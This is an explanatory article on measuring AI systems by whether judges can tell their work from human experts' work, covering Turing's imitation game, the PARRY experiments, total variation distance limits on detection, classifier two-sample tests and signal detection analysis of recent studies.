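# Measuring AI by whether its work can be told apart from an expert's

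## The idea of telling AI work from expert work

One way to measure an AI system is to mix its work with work by human experts and see how well a judge can tell which is which. For example, a researcher might collect twenty short research reports on the same kind of problem, ten by specialists and ten by a language model, a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. The researcher removes the names, shuffles the reports and asks a judge to label each one "expert" or "AI". If the judge gets nearly all of them right, the model's reports differ from the specialists' in some way the judge can see. If the judge does no better than guessing, this judge found no usable difference in these twenty reports.

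The judge can be a person or a program, and a program trained to judge is called a classifier. The judge compares the model's work with the ten specialist reports, which form the reference set. Ten reports by first-year doctoral students would make a very different test from ten by leaders of the field, even with the same model.

Suppose the judge labels seven of the model's ten reports "AI", and two of the specialists' ten as well. The judge is then right about seven of the model's reports and eight of the specialists', or fifteen out of twenty. Guessing would get ten right on average, which is called the chance level. With only twenty reports, luck matters a good deal. A judge who flips a coin for every report gets twelve or more right about one time in four, but fifteen or more only about one time in fifty.

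The false-positive rate is the share of human work that the judge wrongly labels as AI-made, here two out of ten, or 20%. It should be reported separately because a missed AI report only makes the model look better, while a false positive can lead to a person being accused. How much to trust an "AI" label also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are AI-made. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all essays come from AI, 95% of its flags are right. If only one essay in a hundred does, 10,000 essays yield 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about 16% of flags are right.

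Accuracy and false positives both shift with how ready the judge is to say "AI". The organizer can avoid this by asking the judge to score how AI-like each report seems, say from 0 to 100, and using the scores to calculate the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random AI report gets a higher score than a random human one. Ten reports of each kind make a hundred pairs, and if the AI report has the higher score in eighty of them, the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

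A claim that AI work is indistinguishable from expert work should state who the judges were, what they saw, and how many items they labeled. A specialist with a day to study a model's reports might easily recognize them as AI work, even if a reader with five minutes could not.

### Source, quality and correctness

The judge of the twenty reports decides only who made each one (the source question). How good the work is (the quality question) and whether it is true (the correctness question) are separate. Suppose the model writes a report on whether a drug lowers blood pressure. Reviewers find it clear and well designed, and rate it above most of the specialists' reports. But the analysis counts some patients twice, and correcting the mistake makes the effect vanish, so the report's conclusion is false. The same pile could hold a clumsy but correct report by a specialist, and a judge who labeled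 both sources correctly still would not know which report to believe.

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), a study of Turing-style tests for language and vision, also separates correctness from resemblance to human work. Two agents that name the objects in an image may produce different lists that are both correct. The judge in the test decides only whether a human or a machine produced the list.

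Outside an experiment, even the question of whether a person or an AI produced a piece of work can be hard to answer. While writing the paper, Schnell asked GPT-5.6 Pro about the problem, took early structures and parts of early drafts from it, rewrote most sections, and then had two AI models criticize the manuscript. Neither "human" nor "AI" describes that process, so anyone who wants to count a judge's errors must first decide what "AI-made" means. An editor also doesn't know who wrote each submission, as the organizer of the twenty-report test does. Schnell distinguishes attribution (identifying the kind of source that best explains a text) from authentication (tying a text to a particular person) and compliance (whether that person kept to the rules). Style might support an attribution, but it cannot establish authentication or compliance by itself.

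### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) turned the source question into a scientific test. Turing thought the words "machine" and "think" were too unclear for anyone to settle whether machines can think, so he replaced the question with a game that had an observable outcome. A man and a woman, both out of sight, type answers to an interrogator's questions, and the interrogator must say which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

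The original benchmark was the success rate of a human impostor. If interrogators pick out the woman 60% of the time when a man plays against her, a machine does as well as the man if they also pick her out 60% of the time when the machine takes his place. The version people now call the Turing test is simpler, with one human, one machine, and a judge who must say which is the machine. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

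One of Turing's sample exchanges shows that an answer can seem human without being correct. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the reply is 105621, which is too low by 100. The error would lower the score on an arithmetic exam, but it helps in the imitation game because a fast and exact answer would give a machine away.

Turing recognized that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet fail the imitation game because it does it so differently from a person. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. Passing is therefore informative, but a machine may fail just because it is different from a person.

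Two years later Turing replaced the lone interrogator with a jury. He described the new design in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. The BBC recorded it on January 10, 1952, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Each jury judges many times, and sometimes it really is dealing with a man rather than a machine. This design is already close to the twenty reports, which also include many items, some of them by humans.

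### PARRY and the psychiatrists

The use of expert judges began with PARRY, a program from the early 1970s by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues at Stanford. PARRY simulated a paranoid patient in a first psychiatric interview. It scanned each typed sentence for signs of malice, raised or lowered variables for fear, anger and mistrust, and picked a reply from lists of ready-made sentences.

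Eight psychiatrists each interviewed one real patient and PARRY, a computer simulation of paranoia, by teletype. The researchers did not tell them beforehand that a program was involved. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) explained in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes* that interviewers who know about the program ask questions meant to expose it instead of the ones a psychiatrist would ask. A helper corrected the interviewers' typing errors before PARRY received the text.

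Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, then tested whether other people could tell the program from a patient. They mailed each of 100 psychiatrists a pair of transcripts, one of an interview with a patient and one of an interview with PARRY. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) identified the program correctly. In case psychiatrists knew too little about computers, the researchers also tried 100 computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right.

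This apparent pass came from a lenient test. With only 41 replies, the 95% confidence interval for the psychiatrists' accuracy runs from about 36% to 66%, so their true accuracy could have been nearly two in three. Only three patients supplied the eight human interviews, and one of them gave six, according to Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974). Nobody had asked either "patient" a question designed to catch a machine. Colby and Hilf wrote that their program would fail if expert judges could do the interviewing.

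The most damaging evidence against the test came from the team's own follow-up. They built a version of PARRY that picked its replies at random, whatever the interviewer had typed, and sent transcripts to 200 more psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 were right, again no better than chance. Colby concluded in *Validation* that when a random program passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak."

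A comment from one of the original interviewers suggests why. When PARRY gave an irrelevant answer about gangsters, the psychiatrist noticed but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. If the human work in the reference set is erratic, a judge can easily excuse the machine's failures. This should happen less with expert research reports, though a reader can still excuse an odd paragraph as an author's quirk.

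Colby and Hilf learned more by asking a different question. In *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (1973), they had another 400 psychiatrists rate transcripts on twelve traits. PARRY scored higher than the patients on failure to understand language, thought disorder, bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness. The patients scored higher on delusions, with an average of 3.06 against 1.51. The random version of PARRY was rated more thought-disordered and more bizarre than the ordinary one. The builders needed to know how PARRY's transcripts differed from the patients', and judges who could not name the source could still, on average, tell them.

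### Scientists as players and judges

Turing's game tests breadth, since the interrogator may ask about anything from poetry to chess. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had spent decades on expert systems, programs that rivaled specialists in one narrow domain but would have failed Turing's game. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (2003) proposed a version that tests depth of reasoning instead. The organizers pick three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each, a computer and a member of the US National Academy answer the same judge, who is another Academy member from that field. The judge poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as they would with a colleague. The exchange can stay in the field's jargon, so the result does not depend on everyday language. Repeated rounds with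 new pairs of scientists improve the statistics. The computer passes if the judge in at least one field cannot reliably pick it out.

Feigenbaum also pointed out that a machine far better than the best scientists would be easy to spot, because it would offer correct or interesting theories that no human had reached. The judge's accuracy could therefore fall toward chance as a machine approaches expert level and rise again as it moves past, so a judge who is right 90% of the time may be looking at a machine much worse than the experts or much better.

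This assumes that the superb machine does not hold back. Turing assumed that the best strategy in the game is to answer as a person would. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, ranks agents by their ability to imitate each other. Agent A counts as at least as intelligent as agent B if A, when told to pretend to be B, can fool B itself, meaning that B picks out the impostor at most slightly more than half the time. A stronger agent can then beat a weaker one by imitating it. For the ranking to be consistent, A should beat C whenever A beats B and B beats C, but Mitropolsky proves this only for a special class of agents and a modified game. The proposal also shows that a machine may fail to pass as an expert either because it cannot do the expert's work or because it is not trying to look like the expert.

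The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano applied the idea to scientific research. His *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021) called for AI systems that, by 2050, would do research largely on their own, make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and match the best human scientists so closely in quality that their work could not be told apart. The challenge would count as practically achieved once the prize committee had to worry about who or what a candidate was. Kitano cited Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, as a case where experts took a major contribution seriously without meeting its author.

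Kitano's main target is quality, and he left open whether an AI system that achieved it would pass Feigenbaum's test or make discoveries in a recognizably different way. The second outcome would arguably suit him better, since his stated purpose is an alternative form of science.

### From conversation to finished work

In Kitano's scenario, the scientist may be visible only through publications. The test can now be run this way in practice. *The more you automate, the less you see*, a paper on the pitfalls of AI scientists, lists several systems that generate hypotheses, run experiments and write the paper, including The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory. The judge receives a finished document and can no longer ask questions.

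Feigenbaum's astrophysicist could ask why a calculation ignores some effect, dislike the answer, and press further. The reader of a finished paper has only what the author chose to include. Schnell describes this as a difference in experimental design. Even the best possible judge is limited by how much the two sources overlap, which statisticians express as the total variation distance between them. An interrogator, unlike a reader, can reduce the overlap by choosing questions that the two sources answer differently. A free interrogator could still use a fixed list of questions, so being able to choose each question based on the last answer can never hurt the best judge and may help a lot.

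A finished paper has the advantage of being longer than a five-minute chat, so it can carry more traces of its source. The extra text cannot make an ideal judge less accurate, but real judges may not use it well. PARRY's mail-in judges were an early case partway between questioning a writer and reading finished work, since they read answers to questions that somebody else had asked. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (2024) found that people who only read chat transcripts were less accurate than the interrogators who had held the conversations. A model could therefore pass on its finished papers and still fail Feigenbaum's test in the same field, when a specialist asks about the intermediate steps.

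## The best possible judge

The overlap between two sources limits how well even the best judge can tell them apart. To calculate that limit, statisticians treat each source as a probability distribution, a list of all the reports it might produce with the probability of each. Schnell pictures two lotteries, one for human texts and one for AI texts. The judge sees a ticket and has to say which lottery it came from.

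Suppose, to keep the lotteries small, that the reports differ only in how many caveats they contain:

| Caveats | Share of expert reports | Share of AI reports | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | Expert |
| One | 30% | 20% | Expert |
| Two | 20% | 30% | AI |
| Three | 10% | 40% | AI |

The best judge knows both columns of percentages and attributes each report to the source that more often writes reports with that number of caveats. Out of 100 expert and 100 AI reports, this judge mislabels 30 AI reports (10 with no caveats and 20 with one) and 30 expert reports (20 with two caveats and 10 with three). The error rate is 30%, and nobody who sees only the caveats can do better. The judge uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a report is from one source than from the other. Three caveats are four times as probable from the AI as from an expert, but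 one expert report in ten still has three.

The general calculation follows the same steps. Let H(x) be the probability that the human source produces report x, and A(x) the probability that the AI source does. With equal numbers of each, the best judge picks the source with the larger probability. The errors come from the source with the smaller one, so report x adds ½ min(H(x), A(x)) to the error rate. Adding up all possible reports gives

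best error = ½ Σ min(H(x), A(x)).

The sum is the overlap between the two sources, 0.6 in the example. The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half the gap between them, and each source's probabilities add up to 1. The overlap is therefore 1 − ½ Σ |H(x) − A(x)|. The part after the minus sign is the total variation distance (TV), so

best error = (1 − TV)/2.

In the example, TV is 0.4 and the best error is 0.3, as before. If the sources are identical, TV is 0 and the best judge can only guess. A judge can avoid all errors only if TV is 1, which means the two sources could never write the same report. If the numbers of human and AI reports are unequal, the best rule also depends on the base rate.

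TV is specific to a pair of sources and to what the judge sees. Human writing has no single distribution, as Schnell points out, since a mathematician proving a lemma and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write very differently. AI writing has no single distribution either, because a model's output changes with its version, prompt and settings. Asking the model in the example to leave out caveats changes TV. TV can also rise if the judge sees the whole report instead of just the number of caveats, but even with a long report it need not reach 1.

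### Working back from a judge's score

Nobody knows the two distributions for real research reports, so nobody can calculate their TV this way. But a judge's score gives a lower limit. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, uses an equivalent definition, in which TV is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two sources. One such event is "this judge labels the report AI". For AI reports, its probability is the share the judge catches, and for human reports it is the false-positive rate. The share caught minus the false-positive rate therefore can't exceed TV.

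Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI reports and the share of human reports that a judge labels correctly. If it is a, the share caught minus the false-positive rate equals 2a − 1, so

TV ≥ 2a − 1.

A judge with 70% balanced accuracy proves that TV is at least 0.4, and one with 90% proves that it is at least 0.8. One such judge is enough to show that the two sources differ. A judge with 50% proves only that TV is at least 0, which is always true, so the sources may still differ in ways that a better judge would detect.

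These limits hold for a judge's true accuracy, which a small test can only estimate roughly. The judge in the earlier example labeled fifteen of twenty reports correctly, and if that judge's true accuracy were 75%, TV would be at least 0.5. But the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 53% to 89%, and at 53% the lower limit on TV is only 0.06.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a similar limit for the AUROC. Imagine a square plot with the false-positive rate along the bottom and the share of AI items caught up the side. As a judge becomes readier to say "AI", both rise from 0 to 1 and trace a curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. The curve can never be more than TV above the diagonal, and it can never leave the square. This puts a triangle in the top left corner out of reach. Its two short sides have length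 1 − TV and its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting it from the whole square gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At a TV of 0.1 this is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than guessing.

| TV | Accuracy of the best judge | Upper limit on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.595 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 |

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved that the limit is tight, meaning that for a given human distribution they could construct an AI distribution and a judge that reach it exactly. For most pairs of sources, even the best judge falls short of the limit. In the caveat example, the best judge's AUROC is 0.75, while the limit is 0.82.

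The TV must be much higher if false positives have to be rare. To catch 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of human ones, a judge needs the TV to be at least 0.89.

From this bound they argued that detection will get harder as models improve, because better models imitate human text more closely. They tested this assumption on artificial three-symbol sequences, where they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the true distribution. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with the kind of web text it had learned from. Real text has too many possible sequences to count, so they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the models got bigger. This is fairly weak evidence about TV for the full text, because merging words into five groups hides most of the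 differences between the sources. The argument also applies only to models that are getting better at imitation, and as Feigenbaum noticed, a machine that outdoes the experts may become easier to spot.

### Many items from one source

Even when the TV for one report is low, a judge with several reports by the same author may still be able to tell whether an AI wrote them. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) gave this reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. In their example, one post might reveal almost nothing about whether a Twitter account is a bot, but the judge can examine many posts from the same account.

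Suppose the same source, either a specialist or the model, wrote every report in a stack. A judge labels each report and attributes the stack to the source with the most labels. The judge is right about each report 55% of the time, whichever source wrote it, and the errors are independent. With 270 reports, the number of correct labels averages 148.5, with a standard deviation of about 8.2. The majority is wrong only if that number falls below 135, which is 1.65 standard deviations below the average, so the judge is right about the stack about 95% of the time. With 100 reports, that falls to about 84%. If the judge were right about each report only 51% of the time, reaching 95% would take almost 6,800 reports.

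Chakraborty and colleagues make the same point using the TV between whole stacks. This TV never falls as the stacks grow, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast unless the two sources are identical. They put the number of items needed for a given AUROC at roughly 1/TV², where TV is the value for single items, so a TV ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many items.

That fits the voting example, where the evidence is spread thinly over all the reports. It is too pessimistic if a few reports reveal their source. Suppose one AI report in ten contains a phrase that no specialist ever uses, and the AI's reports are otherwise indistinguishable from specialists' reports. TV is 0.1 and the best judge of a single report is right 55% of the time, just as before. But a judge who looks for the phrase in a stack needs 22 reports instead of 270 to be right 95% of the time.

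Both calculations assume that all the reports in a stack have the same source. If the model wrote half of them and a specialist wrote the other half, the vote has no right answer. The calculations also assume independence. Sadasivan and colleagues objected that sentences in one document are often correlated, and that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays to check one assignment. If the 270 reports came in 27 groups of ten, and the judge were always right or wrong about a whole group together, the vote would be right only about 70% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues also have a version of their result for dependent items, where the number required grows with the size of the groups and the strength of the dependence.

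Independence is especially doubtful when one person wrote all the reports. A judge may be right about 55% of reports by specialists in general and still be wrong about most reports by one specialist who writes like a model. Reading more of that specialist's reports would make the judge more confident in the wrong answer.

The experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues show that more text helps, but probably by less than they measured. They trained a simple classifier on human and machine-written passages, using only which words each passage contained. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. If the scores followed bell curves, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. The rest of the gain may come from the way they built the pairs, which also gave the classifier more examples to learn from.

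They also estimated the AUROC of the best possible judge from runs of consecutive words. It rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for runs of six. But most six-word runs are so rare that even two collections of human articles would share few of them, so part of this increase would appear even if the sources did not differ.

As Ghosal and colleagues explain, the two results are compatible. Which one matters depends on how much text from one source the judge has. A reader with a single anonymous report faces the limit for one item, but a laboratory testing whether its model's reports differ from experts' can produce thousands, so that limit doesn't apply.

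### Judges with limited means

The best possible judge knows the exact distributions of AI and expert work and can carry out any calculation. Real judges have seen only some examples and have limited time, so "indistinguishable" is formally defined relative to a class of judges, such as all programs up to a certain size. A judge's advantage is the share of AI work it labels "AI" minus the share of expert work it labels "AI". Two sources are indistinguishable to a class of judges, up to a tolerance ε, if no judge in the class has an advantage greater than ε. If the class contains every possible judge, the largest advantage is the total variation distance (TV), but it can be much lower for a smaller class.

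The idea comes from cryptography. In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali called encryption secure if an efficient program without the key could do hardly better than guess which of two messages had been encrypted. Even with secure encryption, a judge with unlimited computing power could always tell an encrypted "yes" from an encrypted "no". The two can never be the same, or the recipient could not read the message, so the TV between them is 1.

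Andrew Yao applied the same standard to random numbers in 1982. A generator is good enough if no efficient program can tell its output from true coin flips. Yao also showed that if an efficient program can tell them apart, another can predict the next bit from the earlier ones better than chance.

The distinction matters for AI text because a language model usually picks its words with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short starting number, the seed, into a long series of random-looking choices. There are far fewer seeds than possible texts, so the model can write only a tiny fraction of the texts that true randomness would allow. A human is very unlikely to write one of those texts, so the TV is close to 1 and the AUROC limit is useless. Sadasivan and colleagues answered this objection by considering only judges who don't know the seed and have a feasible amount of computing time.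 Such judges gain almost nothing from the model's restricted range of texts, so the limit still holds for them with a tiny correction. This requires a generator strong enough for cryptography, and many ordinary ones are not.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) linked the definition to how language models learn. In training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). If a judge can tell the model's passages from real ones, the model would predict better by giving slightly less probability to the passages the judge flags as fake. So if making the model somewhat larger can't improve its predictions, no such judge is left. The training procedure never has to find the judge, because any such judge would mean the predictions could still be improved.

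Cao and Vempala proved this for recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time while updating a memory. The judges are also recurrent networks, of limited size and running time. They are given everything written so far but judge only the next k tokens. The model's size has to grow with k, the size of the judges and the precision required, but not with the length of the document.

The proof assumes that training finds the best possible network of each size, which real training does not guarantee. It also allows the model a running time that grows exponentially with k, which obscures how much harder an answer can be to find than to check. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A judge can check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them may take much longer, and for large enough numbers a model that writes token by token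 will fail. The same could happen with a research report if a mistake is easier to find than to avoid. Even a perfect result would show only that the model matches its training text, and experts wrote only some of that text.

### Estimating the difference in practice

The most direct way to look for a difference is to train a judge. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes how to do this. The researcher labels every item with its source, shuffles the items and splits them into two sets, trains a classifier on one set, measures its accuracy on the other, and calculates how often guessing would do as well. The last step is easy because each label is a coin flip if the sources are identical. This is a pooled test, which combines many judgments to determine whether two sources differ at all. The classifier's true accuracy, a, also gives a lower limit on TV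 of 2a − 1.

Their formula for the test's power, the chance that it detects a real difference, gives the number of test items needed. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, the researcher needs about 620 test items for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. The vote on the stack of reports needed fewer because it only had to distinguish 55% from 45%, rather than from 50%. Items used to train the classifier can't be used to test it, so improving the classifier often leaves fewer items for the test.

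Accuracy also gives the same weight to a narrow guess and a near certainty. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) proposes using the classifier's probabilities instead. A perfect classifier's probabilities would give the likelihood ratio, up to a known constant.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried their test on papers from a machine learning conference. At a significance level of 1%, it distinguished papers on Bayesian inference from papers on neuroscience in all 500 trials. When both samples were about Bayesian inference, it wrongly distinguished them in only 0.2% of trials. So the method works on research papers, but the classifier could use any difference between them, including the topic. If AI reports and expert reports were about different subjects, it would separate them just as easily.

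A difference can also be real but trivial. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared photographs with computer-generated images, every test was almost perfectly accurate, whether the images looked good or bad. The generators left faint checkerboard patterns in the pixels, which were enough to tell the images apart. To get a useful ranking, the researchers had to describe each image by features from a network trained on natural photographs. In AI reports, the equivalent might be a punctuation habit that always identifies the model but has nothing to do with its science.

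Those images came from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). One network, the generator, produces examples, and a second, the discriminator, acts as a judge during training by estimating the probability that an example is real. The discriminator learns to tell real examples from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator rates as real. For any example, the ideal discriminator's estimate is the real source's probability of producing it divided by the sum of both sources' probabilities of producing it. In the caveat example, it would give a report with three caveats a 20% chance of being by a specialist.

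Against this ideal judge, the generator minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that, like TV, is zero only if the two distributions are equal. When they are equal, the ideal discriminator outputs one half for every example, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out.

Real discriminators are finite networks trained on finite samples. A discriminator that falls short of the ideal gives only a lower bound on the divergence, according to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022). An output of one half may therefore come from a perfect generator or a weak discriminator. A discriminator may also have adapted to the quirks of the generator it trained with, so Lopez-Paz and Oquab train a new one on fresh examples to evaluate that generator.

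Copying is harder to catch. Suppose a model has memorized one excellent expert report and outputs it every time. A judge who sees a single copy, and knows how experts write but not what the model tends to write, has no reason to call it AI. Yet the total variation distance (TV) is close to 1, because the model never writes any of the other reports that experts write. A judge who sees two of the model's reports will notice at once that they are identical. If the model has memorized thousands of reports, repeats will turn up only in a large sample.

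Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) addressed this problem in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* with a measure called HUSE. The best judge needs only two numbers about each text, its probability under the human source and its probability under the model. The researchers took the model probability directly from the model. For the human probability, they used the average of 20 crowdworkers' ratings of how typical the sentence was. On Reddit comments, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with how often the sentences actually occurred.

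A simple classifier then gives each sentence the most common label among the 16 sentences whose two numbers are closest to its own. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 0 when the classifier separates the sources perfectly and 1 when it does no better than chance. With the best possible judge, HUSE would be exactly 1 − TV.

The combination mattered most when the researchers lowered a model's temperature, which makes it choose its most probable words more often. For a model that wrote news headlines, the score based on human ratings alone rose from 0.58 to 0.92, which suggested that its headlines were almost indistinguishable from journalists'. But the full HUSE score fell from 0.53 to 0.26, which means the classifier was right 87% of the time. Individual headlines looked better, but the model had almost stopped producing the less predictable ones that journalists write, such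 as "NFL's Bills shake up front office."

HUSE can show that a model is far from the human source but not that it is close, because a judge with better information might still find a difference. It also requires the probability the model assigns to each text, which the developer may not release. Hashimoto and colleagues tested it on single sentences, using 100 written by humans and 100 by machines for each task. Applying it to research reports would be much harder, because raters would have to judge how typical a whole report is of expert work, which few people could do reliably.

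## How to run the test

Anyone who runs this test must choose whose work to use, how to prompt the AI, what to show the judges and how to analyze their answers, and each choice can change the score. In *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) ran the test on exam problems in undergraduate game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions. They mixed problems written by professors with problems written by OpenAI's GPT-5. The judges were 35 doctoral students in economics and 32 undergraduates who had taken a game theory course. Each judge labeled 40 problems as written by a human or by AI, for 2,680 labels in total.

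The judges were right 50.9% of the time on average, barely better than chance. But when the researchers pooled all the labels, they got a p-value of 0.014, meaning that the judges would have had a 1.4% chance of doing at least this well if the two sources were identical. The researchers concluded that the sources differ. They are probably right, but the pooled test is weaker evidence than it seems. They got better evidence by training a simple classifier on nine features of each problem, such as its number of words and equations. It correctly labeled 67% to 70% of the problems it had not seen.

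### Choosing and preparing the work

For the reference set, the researchers asked colleagues at Berkeley, Columbia, Harvard, Penn and Yale for problem sets and exams from the past decade. They received about 150 problems, dropped a few outside the standard syllabus, and used 90. GPT-5's prompt listed standard topics, so dropping the unusual problems kept judges from recognizing professors' work by topic alone. But professors do stray from the syllabus, and this test can't detect that.

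GPT-5 wrote problems under two prompts. The short one gave it the role of an economics professor, the list of topics and an instruction to be original. The long one was 277 lines and included a warning that an expert would try to catch GPT-5, along with a copy of that expert's instructions. The long prompt doesn't seem to have made the problems harder to detect. Judges who saw solutions were right 51.9% of the time with the long prompt and 50.3% with the short one, and the classifier was right 70% of the time with the long prompt and 67% with the short one. Both differences could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the long prompt did any harm.

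In other tests, the prompt greatly affects the results. In the main experiments of *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each judge chatted with a person and a program for five minutes, then said which was the person. With a basic prompt, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 36% of the time. With a prompt to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, they picked it 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen chose their prompt in an earlier exploratory study, which is better than trying several in the main test and reporting the best.

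Golub and colleagues wanted their judges to look at the content of the problems and ignore the writing style. They had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro reduce every problem to a terse summary and write a new problem from it, requiring that the original solution still be correct. Other studies changed the text less. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* corrected people's typos and removed statements that gave away the source. *The detectability paradox* only stripped the formatting from medical reports before doctors and medical students judged them.

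Rewriting every problem by the same procedure can't make the sources easier to separate for the best possible judge, because that judge could rewrite the originals the same way before comparing them. So if judges can separate the rewritten problems, the originals must also differ, but if they can't, the originals may still differ in ways that the rewriting removed. The 50.9% therefore applies only to problems in Gemini's words, not to problems in the professors' original wording.

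The rewriting also makes the classifier's most consistent clue harder to interpret. That clue is the number of words in the solution divided by the number in the problem, which averaged 2.27 for the professors, 1.96 for GPT-5 with the short prompt and 1.66 with the long one. Golub and colleagues take this to mean that professors' problems require more reasoning for the same amount of setup. They may be right, but Gemini wrote the final version of every problem and solution, so the ratio also depends on how Gemini expands each kind of summary.

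### What the judges see and how hard they try

Some judges saw only the problems, while others also saw Gemini's solutions. Among labels given with medium or high confidence, 53.4% were right when judges saw the solutions and 50.0% when they didn't. Golub and colleagues conclude that the sources differ visibly only in what a problem requires of the solver. This is plausible, but the 3.4-point gap has a standard error of about 2.7, so it could easily be due to chance.

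The judges may also have missed differences they could have detected. They spent a median of 30 seconds on each problem. The long prompt had asked for problems that a student could solve within 40 minutes, so few judges could have worked through them. They also had little incentive to, since they earned 50 cents for each correct label on top of a fixed payment. A judge who flipped a coin would expect a bonus of $10, and one who worked hard enough to reach 60% accuracy would expect $12. Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether higher stakes would improve judges' accuracy.

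Researchers can also tell judges the right answer after each trial. The test then measures what judges can learn to notice, rather than what they already notice. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and told one group the right answer after every pair. Golub's judges got no feedback.

The choice of judges also matters. In the five-minute chats, undergraduates in San Diego judged the Llama model, rather than the real person, to be the human 45% of the time. Paid participants from the website Prolific did so 65% of the time, with the same model and persona. The students were chatting with fellow students, so they could ask about things like lunch spots on campus.

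### Sensitivity and bias

Golub's judges were right about 56.9% of the human problems and 45.0% of the AI problems. They did better on the human problems because they answered "human" more often, about 56% of the time, not because they were good at recognizing human work.

Signal detection theory separates how well a judge can tell the sources apart (sensitivity) from how readily the judge answers "AI" (bias). In the simplest version, each item gives the judge an impression of how AI-like it is. Impressions of human work and of AI work follow two bell curves of equal width, and the judge says "AI" when the impression is above a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the curves in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those centers.

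Let H be the share of AI items the judge labels "AI" and F the false-positive rate. The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A positive c means the judge leans toward "human". For Golub's judges, H is 45.0% and F is 43.1%, which gives a d′ of 0.05 and a c of 0.15. These judges had almost no sensitivity and leaned slightly toward "human".

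A judge can have the same bias and still be very good at telling the two sources apart. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers correctly labeled 154 of 160 answers by specialists but only 112 of 160 by chatbots, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.3 and a bias (c) of about 0.63. The readers were right 83% of the time. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, they would have been right about 88% of the time.

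Looking at H and F separately also avoids confusion when one source supplies more samples than the other. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts judged counseling transcripts, two thirds of which had an AI as the therapist. The experts were right 56% of the time, which the researchers called lower than the chance level of 67%. But 67% is the score for always answering "AI", and guessing by coin flip would score 50%. The experts labeled 57% and 60% of the two models' transcripts "AI", and 51% of the human ones, so d′ was about 0.15 and 0.23. The researchers took a d′ below 1 as a sign that the sources were almost indistinguishable. That standard is too generous, because a judge with a d′ just under 1 and a neutral threshold is right 69% of the time.

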